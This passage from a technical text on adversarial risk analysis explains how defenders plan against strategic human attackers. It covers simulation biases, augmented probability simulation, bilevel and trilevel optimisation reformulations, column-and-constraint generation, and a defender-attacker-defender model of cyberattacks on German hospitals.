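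The defender's choice adds an error in the opposite direction from the one caused by the attacker's maximum. She picks the plan with the lowest estimated loss, and that estimate is probably too low. With 40 equally good plans and a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate is about 0.22 below the true value. The two errors need not cancel.

Predicting the attack wrongly can do more harm than either bias. In the earlier example of a company with ten levels of computer security and a hacker whose appetite for risk is known ($e=1$), level 8 is the lowest that deters him. The margin is narrow, since his expected utility at that level is 0.92 if he attacks and 1 if he stays away.

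Suppose the analyst estimates the attacker's utility from 100 draws per level. An attack on level 8 looks worthwhile if it succeeds in at least seven draws, which happens in 23% of runs. At level 7 he wrongly looks deterred in 12% of runs. If she calculates everything else exactly, she recommends level 8 in 67% of runs, level 9 in 21%, and level 7 or lower in 12%. Choosing level 9 by mistake wastes €50,000, while choosing level 7 leaves the company with a risk that it dislikes as much as a certain loss of €2.7 million. The search for a cheap plan favours levels where the simulation has missed an attack. With 1,000 draws per level, she recommends level 8 in 96% of runs and level 9 in nearly all the others.

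A forecast over many possible attackers changes more gradually, since only those who are nearly indifferent can switch. But simulating more attackers does not correct the error from using too few draws to estimate each one's decision. If the hacker's appetite for risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the true chance of an attack at level 8 is 42%. With only ten draws per attack ($Q=10$), the forecast converges to 30% as $J$ grows. With 100 draws, it converges to 39%. Rainforth and colleagues prove more generally that the inner and outer samples must usually both grow, and that the estimate converges to a wrong answer if the inner sample is fixed.

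They also show how quickly the cost of accuracy rises. Let $T$ be the total number of draws and $k$ the number of levels of nesting, with $k=0$ for ordinary Monte Carlo. For smooth problems, the best guaranteed rate for the mean squared error is

$$T^{-2/(k+2)}.$$

Cutting the typical error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many draws without nesting, 1,000 times as many with one level of nesting and 10,000 times as many with two. A maximum has a kink where the best option changes, and the guarantee is weaker for functions with kinks. It guarantees only that 10,000 times as many draws are enough with one level and a million times as many with two. Rainforth and colleagues also tested a problem with a jump, in which a clinic treats a patient only if the simulated chance of success exceeds 35%, and the error still fell at the rates they had predicted.

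For one level of nesting in a smooth problem, the theory recommends making the outer sample proportional to the square of the inner one. That holds for very large samples, but Rainforth and colleagues found that a more even split did better with a small budget. The same is true of the hacker's attack on level 8. With a million draws, using 1,000 attackers and 1,000 outcomes each gives a typical forecast error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 2.9 for 10,000 attackers and 100 outcomes each.

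### Getting more from the same draws

After the analyst chooses a plan, the simplest precaution is to rerun the simulation for that plan with new random draws and report the new figure, which was not selected for being the lowest of 40. She must also rerun the attacker's part of the simulation, because if the first run wrongly showed that level 7 deters the hacker, new outcomes drawn from the same forecast would repeat the mistake.

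Fresh samples correct the reported loss but do not improve the choice of plan. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment that can do both, by pulling each estimate towards what the analyst expected before the simulation. If she expected losses to vary between plans with a standard deviation of 0.1, and her estimates also have a standard error of 0.1, each estimate moves halfway to the average she expected. Noisier estimates move further, which can change the ranking of the plans.

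*Common random numbers* make comparisons between plans more precise. The analyst tests every plan against the same simulated attackers and random inputs, so a run of bad luck affects all plans alike. If the errors in two estimates each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 0.045, compared with 0.14 if the errors were independent. To simulate the hacker's attack, the analyst can draw a number between 0 and 1 and count the attack as successful at level 8 if the number is below 0.05 and at level 7 if it is below 0.10. Level 7 can then never look safer than level 8 by chance. All the estimates may still be too high or too low together, so she needs the fresh run at the end.

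Most of the computing effort should go to near-ties. Ekin and colleagues suggest a short pilot run at several decisions, then setting $Q$ and $P$ from the largest variance found, which is safe but wasteful. For the hacker with $e=1$, making the gap between attacking and staying away three times the standard error takes about a dozen draws at level 0, 580 at level 7 and 2,700 at level 8. It is better to start with a small sample everywhere and add draws only where the two best options are still close. If two attacks are exactly equal for the attacker, extra draws will not separate them. The analyst should then calculate the defender's loss under both, since the two losses may be very different.

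She can also run the inner simulation at only a few decisions and fit a smooth surface through the results, an alternative that Ekin and colleagues mention. Running it at eight of the 40 protection levels would cut the work by four-fifths. She should fit the surface to the attacker's expected utility for each attack and then find his best attack from the fitted values, because his choice can jump from one protection level to the next. A smooth curve through the choices would predict intermediate attacks that no attacker would make.

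### Making the best decision the most frequent one

*Augmented probability simulation*, which Bielza, Müller and Ríos Insua introduced in 1999 for a single decision-maker, uses more computation on promising plans, whereas the nested procedure uses the same amount on every plan. It treats the decision as random too, and sets the probabilities so that the best decision comes up most often.

Let $u(x,\omega)$ be the defender's utility from plan $x$ and outcome $\omega$, and $p(\omega\mid x)$ the probability of that outcome. The utility has to be positive, so the analyst subtracts each loss from a number larger than any possible loss. The *augmented distribution* is

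$$\pi(x,\omega)\propto u(x,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid x).$$

Summing over outcomes gives each plan a probability proportional to its expected utility, so the most probable plan, the *mode*, is the best one.

The largest possible loss at the two sites is 10, so let utility be 11 minus the loss. The best plan, hardening A once and holding one unit, has an expected loss of 3.12 and an expected utility of 7.88. The expected utilities of all six plans sum to 37.08, so the best plan appears 21.3% of the time. Holding both units, which has an expected loss of 3.80, appears 19.4% of the time.

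The analyst usually can't draw from this distribution directly, so she builds a *Markov chain*, a sequence of random steps in which each step depends only on the current position. Ekin and colleagues use one chain for the defender and another inside it for the attacker. The outer chain works as follows.

1. Start from some plan, with an attack and an outcome.
2. Propose a neighbouring plan.
3. Draw an attacker and run the inner chain to find his attack on the proposed plan.
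4. Draw an outcome, given the proposed plan and this attack.
5. Divide the defender's utility from the new outcome by her utility from the current one. Move to the proposed plan with a probability equal to this ratio, or for certain if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay.
6. Record the current plan and return to step 2.

After many steps, the analyst discards the early part of the record, which depends on the starting point, and takes the most frequent plan as the answer. At the two sites, a move from a loss of 6 to a loss of 3 raises utility from 5 to 8 and always goes ahead. The reverse move goes ahead with probability 5/8.

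The inner chain has the same form as the outer one. It holds the plan and the attacker's utility and beliefs fixed and moves among attacks, accepting or rejecting each proposed move based on the attacker's utilities. The attack it visits most often is the attacker's choice. When the defender knows the attacker's utility and beliefs, that choice never changes for a given plan, so the analyst can store and reuse it. When the defender is uncertain about them, the analyst must draw a new attacker and run a new inner chain for each new proposal.

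With $N$ outer steps and $M$ inner steps, the number of draws is $N(2M+5)+2M+4$, or about 20 million for $N=10{,}000$ and $M=1{,}000$. The formula contains neither $|D|$ nor $|A|$, but the number of decisions still matters, because the chains must be long enough to visit the good decisions and show which is better. Ekin and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that the amount of computation does not depend on how many decisions there are. At the two sites, separating frequencies of 21.3% and 19.4% by three standard errors takes about 11,000 independent draws, and a chain needs more because each step resembles the last.

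The remedy for such flat objectives is a *power transformation*. The analyst draws $H$ outcomes for each proposed plan instead of one, and multiplies the $H$ utility ratios together in step 5. Each plan then appears with a probability proportional to its expected utility raised to the power $H$, so the best plan stays the best but stands out more. With $H=20$, the best plan at the two sites appears 79% of the time and the runner-up 13%. About ten independent draws are now enough to separate them, or 200 simulated outcomes, since each draw uses 20.

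The website case needed this transformation. Ekin and colleagues forecast an attack on all 30 days with no protection, and 5 gigabits per second of protection made little difference. They forecast a mix of heavy and light attacks at 10 and no attack at 15 or more. In their model, an attempted flood gets through 44% of the time against 5 gigabits, 3% against 10 and less than 0.1% against 15. Every level from 15 to 195 deters the competitor and the levels differ only in price, so the chain visited them about equally often. Raising $H$ step by step made it easier to identify 15, the cheapest, as the best choice.

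### The published comparison

Ekin and colleagues timed both methods on a small game in which each side commits a share of its resources to defending or attacking a server. They solved it with shares set to the nearest 0.1, which gives each side 11 choices, and to the nearest 0.01, which gives each side 101. For each method, they increased the sample size until 90% of repeated runs found the right decision.

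| Precision | Plain Monte Carlo | Augmented simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 seconds | 0.240 seconds |
| 0.01 | 13.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Plain Monte Carlo was faster than augmented simulation on the coarse grid but slower on the fine one. From the coarse grid to the fine one, its running time rose nearly 2,000-fold, while that of augmented simulation rose tenfold. Ekin and colleagues put the first increase at 200-fold, but their timings give the larger figure. At a precision of 0.001, plain Monte Carlo gave no stable answer even with ten million outer samples. Ekin and colleagues report no time for augmented simulation at that precision.

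The number of steps understates how much computation augmented simulation needs. On the fine grid, its outer chain took 300 steps, but each step drew 6,000 copies of the outcome, or 1.8 million in all. Plain Monte Carlo drew 717,000 outcomes for each of 101 plans, or about 72 million. On the coarse grid, augmented simulation drew more outcomes than plain Monte Carlo, 54,000 against 11,000.

The result supports augmented simulation for large or continuous sets of decisions, but it comes from one game and a comparison with a basic form of Monte Carlo that gave every plan the same number of draws. A version that dropped poor plans early and used common random numbers would have done better, though how much better would have to be tested. The expected utility was also nearly flat around the best decision, so much of the extra computing went into choosing between plans of almost equal value. A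 defender who only wants a good plan may not need that precision.

### What still needs checking

Augmented simulation still solves the attacker's problem inside the defender's, using an inner chain. If that chain is too short, it can return the wrong attack, with the same consequences as a noisy maximum. For the hacker at level 8, the expected utility is 0.92 for attacking and 1 for staying away, so an inner chain without the power transformation spends 48% of its time on attacking and 52% on staying away.

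The analyst also has to judge when a chain has run long enough, usually by starting several from different places and checking whether they agree. The influence of the starting point can fade at a geometric rate. After that, the recorded frequencies still approach their true values at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. It is therefore misleading to contrast the chains' geometric convergence with the slower convergence of ordinary Monte Carlo, as Ekin and colleagues do.

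A high power $H$ makes the chain less likely to accept a worse plan, so it can get stuck on a plan that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Starting with a low $H$ and raising it gradually reduces this risk, as does repeating the run from other starting points.

With six plans, the analyst can easily find the mode by counting how often each one is drawn. When decisions are continuous, hardly any value is drawn twice, so she has to estimate where the draws are densest, and her estimate depends on how much she smooths them.

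The number from which she subtracts the losses also matters. Using 100 instead of 11 at the two sites doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the expected utilities nearly equal, so she needs a power about 13 times as high to separate the two best plans as well as before. The chain gives the best decision but not its expected loss, which she should estimate separately with fresh samples.

### Games with several stages

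The method extends to games in which each side decides more than once. Suppose a government fears that a hostile state will spread false health advice during a pandemic. The government first invests in recognising and rebutting such advice, while the hostile state builds up its means of spreading it. The hostile state then learns of the government's investment and chooses how intense a campaign to run. The government recognises the campaign to some degree and decides how much of its reserve to spend on countering it. These choices affect how many people become infected.

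The calculation takes four rounds of augmented simulation, one for each decision. The first round finds the government's best response to every combination of first investment, campaign intensity and degree of recognition. The second simulates many hostile states to forecast the intensity of the campaign for every pair of investments. The third forecasts how much the hostile state invests, and the fourth finds the government's first investment. In general, a game with $n$ decisions by the defender and $m$ by the attacker takes $n+m$ rounds. Each round passes the value of the best later decision back to the decision before it, as in ordinary backward induction.

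In the second round, the analyst has to assume something about what the hostile state expects the government to do. She can begin with a vague distribution and, once she has solved for the government's response, centre it on that response while leaving some uncertainty. This keeps the forecast from relying on a threat that the government would never carry out, which was the weakness in the forecast for the Somali pirates.

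Each round can be written as one calculation, but a computer has to do it thousands of times. If the analyst divides each quantity in the first round into steps of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, there are $21^3=9{,}261$ situations, each with its own chain. In the second round, steps of 0.025 give 1,681 pairs of investments. With 100 simulated hostile states for each pair, she has to run 168,100 chains. If each chain has 1,000 steps and draws 100 copies of the outcome at each step, the second round alone requires almost 17 billion simulated outcomes. Adding a fourth quantity to the first round, such as hospital capacity with 21 possible values, would raise the number of situations to 194,481.

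Even these grids leave gaps, because the investments proposed in later rounds fall between the grid points. The analyst therefore has to fit a function to the solved cases, for example with a neural network, and use its values in those rounds. For the campaign's intensity, the function must return a probability distribution. If some hostile states would do nothing and others would launch the largest campaign they could, an average would describe neither. After the last round, she should solve the response again at the recommended first investment, with fresh samples and without the fitted function, because a small error in the fit could have made that investment look better than its neighbours.

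## Reformulating the inner problem so that a solver can handle it

A simulation tests decisions one at a time and cannot prove that no untested decision is better. An analyst who can write the loss and both sides' constraints as equations and inequalities can instead give the whole problem to a *solver*, optimisation software that rules out large groups of decisions at once and can often prove that its answer is the best. But a standard solver accepts only a single minimisation or maximisation, and a defender-attacker-defender model has three nested optimisation problems, so the analyst first has to rewrite the inner ones.

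### Why easy problems become hard when nested

Solvers handle very large linear programmes quickly, but putting one inside another can make the combination far harder to solve than either alone. This is partly because the inner decision can change abruptly as the outer one varies. Suppose the attacker values the two sites equally, while the defender values A at 10 and B at 6. She has no reserve and puts $h$ units of hardening into A and $2-h$ into B, so an attack succeeds with probability $0.8\times2^{-h}$ at A and $0.8\times2^{-(2-h)}$ at B. As $h$ rises from 0 to 1, the attacker chooses A and her expected loss falls from 8 to 4. Just past 1, he switches to B and her loss drops to 2.4, then climbs to 4.8 at $h=2$.

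In a *bilevel*, or two-level, problem, the solution of the inner problem is a constraint on the outer one. According to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025), this constraint often makes the set of possible outcomes non-convex, meaning that a point between two possible outcomes may itself be impossible. It can also split the set into disconnected pieces.

*Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) uses a small example to show how hard two-level linear problems can be. The outer variable $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the inner problem maximises $y$ subject to $y\le x$ and $y\le 1-x$. The inner answer is the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, which is zero only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. Requiring $y=0$ in the outer problem therefore makes $x$ a yes-or-no decision, using only linear constraints. Any linear problem with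 yes-or-no decisions can be rewritten this way as a two-level linear problem, so two-level linear problems are *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Pujara and Sinha cite a proof that no such method exists, but the proof assumes P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

A third level makes the problem harder. A question belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Can the attacker cause a loss of at least 100?" belongs to NP when the response is a linear programme, because the computer can take the proposed attack and solve for the response. But for "Can the defender keep the loss below 100 whatever the attacker does?", checking a proposed hardening plan means solving the attacker's problem, which is already NP-hard. Such questions belong to the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of complexity classes in which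 each further alternation between the players can raise the level by one.

*On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) proves that several standard defence problems are among the hardest on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, including protecting a network's shortest path or maximum flow and a well-studied model of power-grid defence. The problem can move up to the third level when the defender's response to the attack also consists of yes-or-no decisions. In one example, a defender vaccinates parts of a network, an attacker releases a virus, and the defender then chooses which parts to quarantine. *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem* (2020) had placed this problem on the third level, and the 2024 paper shows that it stays there even when every vaccination and infection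 uses the same amount of resources.

These cases are typical. Grüne, Johannes and colleagues (2026), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems*, start from 26 classical NP-complete problems, such as packing a knapsack or routing a travelling salesman, and prove that the natural two-level versions are complete for the second level and the three-level versions for the third. Such results concern the worst instances, and solvers often manage particular ones. They do mean that an analyst should not expect to squeeze a general three-level model into one integer programme of reasonable size. (An *integer programme* is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers.)

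### Turning max-min into a single maximisation

The last two levels are easier to combine when the response is a linear programme. Suppose a relief convoy can take road A in 4 hours or road B in 5, and an attacker can damage one road, which adds 3 hours to it. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be 1 for a damaged road and 0 otherwise, and let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the shares of the convoy on each road. The problem is

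$$\max_{a}\;\min_{y\ge0,\;y_A+y_B=1}\;(4+3a_A)\,y_A+(5+3a_B)\,y_B .$$

The convoy's shortest time is also the largest number $z$ that exceeds neither road's time. The analyst can therefore write

$$\max_{a,\,z}\; z\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\le4+3a_A,\quad z\le5+3a_B,\quad a_A+a_B\le1 .$$

The inner minimisation is now a maximisation, so it can be combined with the attacker's maximisation into a single problem. In the solution, the attacker damages A, and the convoy takes B and needs 5 hours. If the attacker could split his effort, he would put two-thirds into A and one-third into B, and the convoy would need 6 hours.

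Every linear programme has such a *dual*, with one variable for each constraint of the original. If the original has an optimal solution, so does the dual, and the two values are equal:

$$\min_{y\ge0}\{c^{\top}y: By\ge b\}=\max_{u\ge0}\{b^{\top}u: B^{\top}u\le c\}.$$

The dual variable $u_i$ is a price, which gives the rate at which the cost rises as constraint $i$ tightens.

It matters where the attack enters. On the roads it changes the costs $c$, which appear in the constraints of the dual, so everything stays linear. An attack that destroys capacity changes $b$ instead, and the dual's objective then contains products of attacks and prices. For a yes-or-no attack $a$ and a price $u$, the analyst can replace the product by a new variable $q\ge0$ with

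$$q\le Ma,\qquad q\le u,\qquad q\ge u-M(1-a),$$

where $M$ is a constant at least as large as any value $u$ might need. If $a$ is 0 then $q$ is 0, and if $a$ is 1 then $q$ equals $u$.

A badly chosen $M$ gives wrong answers without warning. Suppose a clinic needs 10 units of supplies, each missing unit costs 8, and an attack cuts off the whole supply. The loss is 80, but with $M=5$ the solver reports 50 because the constraints also cap the price at 5. A huge $M$ is risky too, because solvers accept tiny rounding errors in $a$ and $M$ magnifies them.

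A reformulation that is linear from the start can outperform methods designed for problems thought too hard to solve exactly. *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (Yeh, 2026) returns to a model that Yeh and colleagues had solved a year earlier with a heuristic search. A defender obstructs nodes and destroys links to lengthen the attacker's shortest route, and must also supply the nodes she has obstructed. Yeh dualised the attacker's shortest-route problem, which accounts for nearly all of the objective. A free solver then proved the best value of that part for all 18 smaller test networks, taking under ten seconds on 17. The resulting plans beat the heuristic's published averages by 3.35% on average, even with supply included in the objective. On the 18 larger networks, the solver found better plans than the heuristic but ran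 out of time before proving them optimal.

Brown and colleagues use two duals to turn their three-level bioterrorism model into a single integer programme. The first dual turns the response problem into a maximisation, which merges with the attacker's. The second turns this merged problem into a minimisation, which merges with the defender's choice of strategy. The second step is possible because the attacker chooses attack probabilities, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so his problem is linear, like the response problem.

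### When the attacker has aims of his own

Merging works only if the attacker and defender care about the same quantity. If the attacker maximises his own utility, the analyst keeps the defender's loss as the objective and adds constraints that only the attacker's best responses satisfy. For a linear inner problem, these are its original constraints, the constraints of its dual, and a condition linking the two. *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) compares two forms of that condition. One sets the original and dual objectives equal. The other, *complementary slackness*, requires that each constraint either holds with equality or has a dual variable of zero. With complementary slackness, the full set of constraints is known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions.

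Solvers can handle each either-or condition with a yes-or-no variable and another constant $M$. With $n$ constraints there are up to $2^n$ combinations, so the difficulty of the nested problem remains. Pineda and Morales (2018), in *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms*, report that this is by far the most common method among power-system researchers, and call for more work on choosing the constants. If $M$ is too small, it can exclude the attacker's true best response, and the defender then prepares for the wrong attack. Earlier researchers had argued that no efficient general method could find a safe value of $M$. The 2023 paper on bilevel linear optimisation shows that such a method exists, at least for linear problems, though a value that is safe in theory may be too large for a solver to compute with reliably.

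All these reformulations need an inner problem that is convex, has continuous variables and meets some technical regularity conditions. Yes-or-no responses violate the second requirement. Suppose an attack damages three clinics, and the defender can hire any of three emergency teams, each of which costs 1 and can serve a different pair of clinics. She needs two teams to serve all three clinics, at a cost of 2. If she could hire half of each team, the cost would be 1.5, and the dual also gives 1.5. An analyst who uses the dual will therefore underestimate the loss by a quarter. Treating the attacker's yes-or-no choices as continuous is safer, because the extra freedom it gives him can only raise the estimated loss.

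If the inner problem is NP-hard, an approximation with a guarantee may be the best available. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints*, study a defender who randomises which nodes of a network to protect against an attacker who wants to hit as many valuable links as possible. Even computing his best attack is NP-hard. They replace the damage $f(x)$ from his best attack on plan $x$ by a simpler function $\tilde f(x)$ with

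$$\tfrac{1}{c_2}\tilde f(x)\le f(x)\le c_1\tilde f(x)\quad\text{for every plan } x.$$

If $\tilde x$ minimises the simpler function $\tilde f$ and $x^*$ is the best plan, then $f(\tilde x)\le c_1\tilde f(\tilde x)\le c_1\tilde f(x^*)\le c_1c_2f(x^*)$. In the paper's problem $c_1c_2=2$, so the defender using $\tilde x$ never suffers more than twice the smallest achievable damage. This bound is loose for a defender spending real money, but it holds for every network.

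### Adding attacks one at a time

A three-level model with a linear response still has the defender's minimisation outside the attacker's maximisation. The analyst could remove the maximisation by listing every attack and requiring the loss from each to stay below some number, but the list may be extremely long. *Column-and-constraint generation*, published in 2013, starts with a short list and adds attacks only when they turn out to affect the solution.

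Let $a^1,\dots,a^K$ be the attacks found so far. The *master problem* is

$$\min_{x,\,\eta,\,y^1,\dots,y^K}\;\eta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \eta\ge L(x,a^k,y^k),\quad y^k\in Y(x,a^k),\quad k=1,\dots,K.$$

Each known attack adds a constraint on $\eta$ and variables (columns) for the response $y^k$ to that attack. The procedure repeats four steps.

1. Solve the master problem. Its value is a *lower bound* on the true optimum, because the attacker can choose only from the list.
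2. Fix the resulting plan $x$ and solve the *subproblem* $\max_a\min_y L(x,a,y)$ over all attacks, using the dual of the response.
3. The value of the subproblem is what this plan really loses at worst, so it is an *upper bound* on the optimum. Keep the lowest one found so far, with its plan.
4. Stop if the two bounds are equal, or close enough. Otherwise add the new attack to the list and return to step 1.

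In the original two-site example, the attacker wants to maximise the defender's loss and the defender detects 70% of attacks. This example needs two iterations, and the list starts with an attack on A.

| Iteration | Known attacks | Master's plan | Lower bound | Worst attack on that plan | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Harden A twice | 2.00 | B | 4.80 |
| 2 | A, B | Harden A once, hold one | 3.12 | B | 3.12 |

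In the first iteration, the master problem's solution repeats the mistake of the analyst who looked only at the more valuable site. The subproblem reveals this mistake, and the second master problem yields the right plan. In this example the list eventually contains every attack, so the method saves no work. It helps when only a few dozen out of millions of attacks ever influence the plan.

*Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) proves that the procedure must stop if the number of plans is finite. When the master problem returns a plan a second time, the worst attack on that plan is already on the list, so the lower bound has reached the upper bound. An analyst who runs out of time earlier still has a plan and knows how far from optimal it can be. That guarantee requires solving the subproblem exactly, because a heuristic search may miss the worst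 attack, and the loss from a weaker attack is not an upper bound.

Brown and colleagues describe a closely related method and compare it to a war game between a blue team and a red team. In their example with six defence strategies and three attacks, the bounds start at 0 and 10, tighten to 2 and 5, and then meet at 3.5. Their defender has to respond without identifying the attack, so the master problem contains a single response for all the listed attacks. With a separate response for each attack, as in the formula above, the defender would lose only 3.0 using the same strategy.

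The analyst has to start again whenever the budget or the operating conditions change. Tönges, Härtel and Braun (2025), in *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience*, avoid this for power grids by listing the worst attacks once, ranked by unserved electricity demand, with between 216 and 526 attacks for each grid configuration. An integer programme then chooses components to protect to block as many attacks as possible from the top of the list down. It takes about a second for grids of up to 120 nodes, and one run can cover several load conditions. The answer is reliable only if the list includes the worst attack that the protection leaves open. Tönges and colleagues also find that the best single component to protect may not be in the best set of two or three, so a utility that buys protection one piece at a time can end up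 with the wrong set.

### The German hospital network

Helfrich and Grass (2026), in *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks*, apply column-and-constraint generation to 62 public hospitals in Baden-Württemberg. Before an attack, a planning authority can pay for hardening, in the form of IT security controls, and for reserve, in the form of backup capacity (such as old but working equipment) and agreements under which hospitals take over each other's procedures. The attacker then moves through an *attack graph*, whose links are steps such as tricking an employee or exploiting a server. Each step takes effort, controls increase the effort needed, and the attacker's total effort is limited. Finally, the hospitals reschedule their procedures over four months, with reduced capacity for the first 14 days.

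The data on procedures come from the hospitals' published quality reports, but Helfrich and Grass had to generate the IT networks artificially. The model has 58 types of procedure and an attack graph with 20,611 nodes and 144,158 links. The defender has the budget for about 20% of the available measures, and the attacker for about 5% of the steps. Solving the model took five days on a 16-core machine.

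The objective of the response problem includes the day the backlog disappears, which requires binary variables, so the problem isn't quite a linear programme. Helfrich and Grass fix those variables when they search for the worst attack, which makes the rest linear. This approximation should do little harm here because recovery time has a weight of only 0.01 per day. Even a 76-day recovery adds less than 1 to an objective of about 860,000.

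The best plan puts 71.7% of the budget into cooperation agreements, 27.4% into backup capacity and 0.9% into controls. It concentrates the agreements and backups in urban areas, where transfers are quick. The worst attack on this plan cuts capacity by up to 20% a day for two weeks. Backup capacity covers much of the first two weeks, and the cooperation agreements then help clear the backlog over about two months. All delays are gone after 76 days, and 0.32% of procedures miss their acceptable time window.

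A test with four hospitals compared combinations of measures. The table gives the objective, which combines delays, missed procedures and recovery, as a percentage of its value with no preparation.

| Measures | Overall objective |
|---|---|
| Cooperation | 93% |
| Controls | 86% |
| Backup capacity | 39% |
| Cooperation and controls | 54% |
| Backup capacity and controls | 38% |
| Backup capacity and cooperation | 37% |
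| All three | 15% |

Cooperation appears to do almost nothing on its own, but adding it to the other two measures more than halves what remains. It would come last if the measures were ranked individually, yet it receives most of the budget in the model of the full network. The comparison doesn't include costs for the seven combinations, so it shows how the measures work together but not which combination is the best value.

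### When several attacks suit the attacker equally well

The solver may have to choose between attacks that are equally good for the attacker but not for the defender. In the earlier example, where the attacker values the two sites equally and detection is 70%, such ties occur under only two of the six whole-unit plans. If the defender holds both units in reserve, the attacker is indifferent between the sites, but she expects to lose 3.80 if he attacks A and 2.28 if he attacks B. If she hardens both sites, he is again indifferent, but she expects to lose 4.00 if he attacks A and 2.40 if he attacks B.

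Under the *optimistic* convention, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, and her best plan is to hold both units, with an expected loss of 2.28. Under the *pessimistic* convention, he breaks ties against her, and her best plan is to harden A once and hold one unit, with an expected loss of 3.12. The reformulation with optimality conditions is optimistic by default, because it lets the solver choose among the attacker's best responses while minimising the defender's loss. A planner who didn't know this would read 2.28 as a forecast, when she might well lose 3.80.

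The pessimistic convention is more natural against an enemy, but it takes more computation. Pujara and Sinha point out that finding the worst of the tied responses in effect adds a third level to a two-level problem. There may also be no best plan, as Salas (2025) shows with a small example in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*. This happens at the two sites if the units are divisible. If the defender moves a small amount of the reserve into hardening A, the attacker strictly prefers B, and her expected loss is barely above 2.28. Moving a smaller amount is always slightly better, but if she moves nothing, the tie returns and she may lose 3.80. In practice, the analyst can require that the attacker prefer B by a fixed margin, which should exceed the likely error in the estimate of his values.

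Ties between the attacker's best options can matter even when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, if the defender's cost depends on which option the attacker chooses as well as on how much he gains. Yeh found this fault in his own earlier model. The defender's supplies had to avoid the attacker's shortest route, and when two routes were equally short, the software used whichever it found first. In a small example with two routes of length 10, supply cost either 7 or 28.6% more, 9, depending on which route the software used. Over sixty random orderings, each cost came up thirty times. On some grids, the tie-break determined whether the defender could supply a node at all.

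His remedy is to keep supplies off every link that lies on any shortest route. If $d_s(u)$ is the distance from the start to $u$, $d_t(v)$ the distance from $v$ to the target and $L_0$ the length of the shortest route, then a link of length $\ell$ from $u$ to $v$ belongs to this "threat corridor" when

$$d_s(u)+\ell+d_t(v)=L_0 .$$

None of these quantities depends on which route the software returns. The rule is stricter than the pessimistic convention, which would block only the worst route. On six of Yeh's benchmark networks, different tie-breaks under the old rule changed the objective by less than 0.001, but in one case they changed the supply cost by 5.3%. Supply had a weight of only 0.001 in the objective, so checking the objective alone would not have revealed the fault.

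### Uncertain attacks and uncertain probabilities

If an attack can succeed or fail, the average over random outcomes returns to the formula. With $p_s$ as the probability of outcome, or *scenario*, $s$, the model becomes

$$\min_x\max_a\sum_s p_s\min_{y_s}L_s(x,a,y_s),$$

and the master problem needs a separate response for every known attack in every scenario. An attack on five sites, each of which may hold or fall, has 32 scenarios, so with 20 known attacks the master problem contains 640 responses. When there are too many, the analyst can sample them. If hardening changes the probabilities, the objective multiplies hardening by responses and is no longer linear. This is manageable when hardening comes in a few fixed levels, because she can work out the probabilities for each level in advance.

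Sometimes no one can assign probabilities to the scenarios. In *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (2026), the authorities do not know the traffickers' network, so the paper uses a collection of plausible networks. A single integer programme picks one set of sites to disrupt to minimise the largest flow remaining in any of these networks. The paper also finds the best set for each network separately and counts how often each site appears in these sets, which shows how much the choice depends on knowing the true network.

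If the probabilities exist but are uncertain, the defender can plan for the worst ones within a set $P$. This is called *distributionally robust* optimisation. It adds a maximisation over $p\in P$ just inside the attacker's, and the two merge into one. With a linear response, the merged problem contains products of the probabilities $p_s$ and the dual variables $u_s$ for each scenario $s$. The analyst can replace each product with a new variable $v_s=p_su_s$. The constraint $B^{\top}u_s\le c$ then becomes $B^{\top}v_s\le p_sc$, which is linear in both $v_s$ and $p_s$.

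Sometimes the extra layer can be removed. Suppose the defender knows only that the detection probability at the two original sites lies between 0.5 and 0.9. No plan does better when detection is worse, so she can use 0.5. Hardening A once and holding one unit then has a worst-case expected loss of 3.6, compared with 4 for hardening both sites and 5 for holding both units.

Rezaei and Wei (2026), in *Robust Network Enhancement*, look for the cheapest set of links to strengthen so that even an opponent's easiest path through a network requires a set amount of effort. The effort for each link is uncertain, and the efforts of different links may be related. Finding the easiest path is simple when the efforts are known. When they aren't, the model multiplies unknown efforts by path choices, and after the usual linearisation the solver can return fractions of paths. Rezaei and Wei's approximation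 gives each link its own range and ignores the relations between links, so the worst case for each link is the bottom of its range. The resulting plan is more cautious than necessary, but no more so than if the defender had raised her target by the largest percentage error in any link's effort, such as 10% when efforts are uncertain by at most 10%. In tests on spanning trees, the approximation ran much faster and stayed close to the exact solutions.

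### Does an all-knowing attacker lead to overspending?

Helfrich and Grass assume, as such models usually do, that the attacker knows the defender's plan and the consequences of everything he might do. But no criminal group knows how 62 hospitals would reschedule their operations, so a hospital association could fairly object that it would be paying to stop an attacker who doesn't exist.

The main safeguard is the limit on the attacker's effort. Without it, he would reach every target and the model would be useless for planning. The analyst can vary the limit and see what changes. In the four-hospital tests, varying it changed the objective by up to 10%, while one increase in the defender's budget cut total delay by as much as 27%. But those tests let the attacker take between 0.5% and 2% of the steps, so they provide little evidence about the 5% allowed in the main study.

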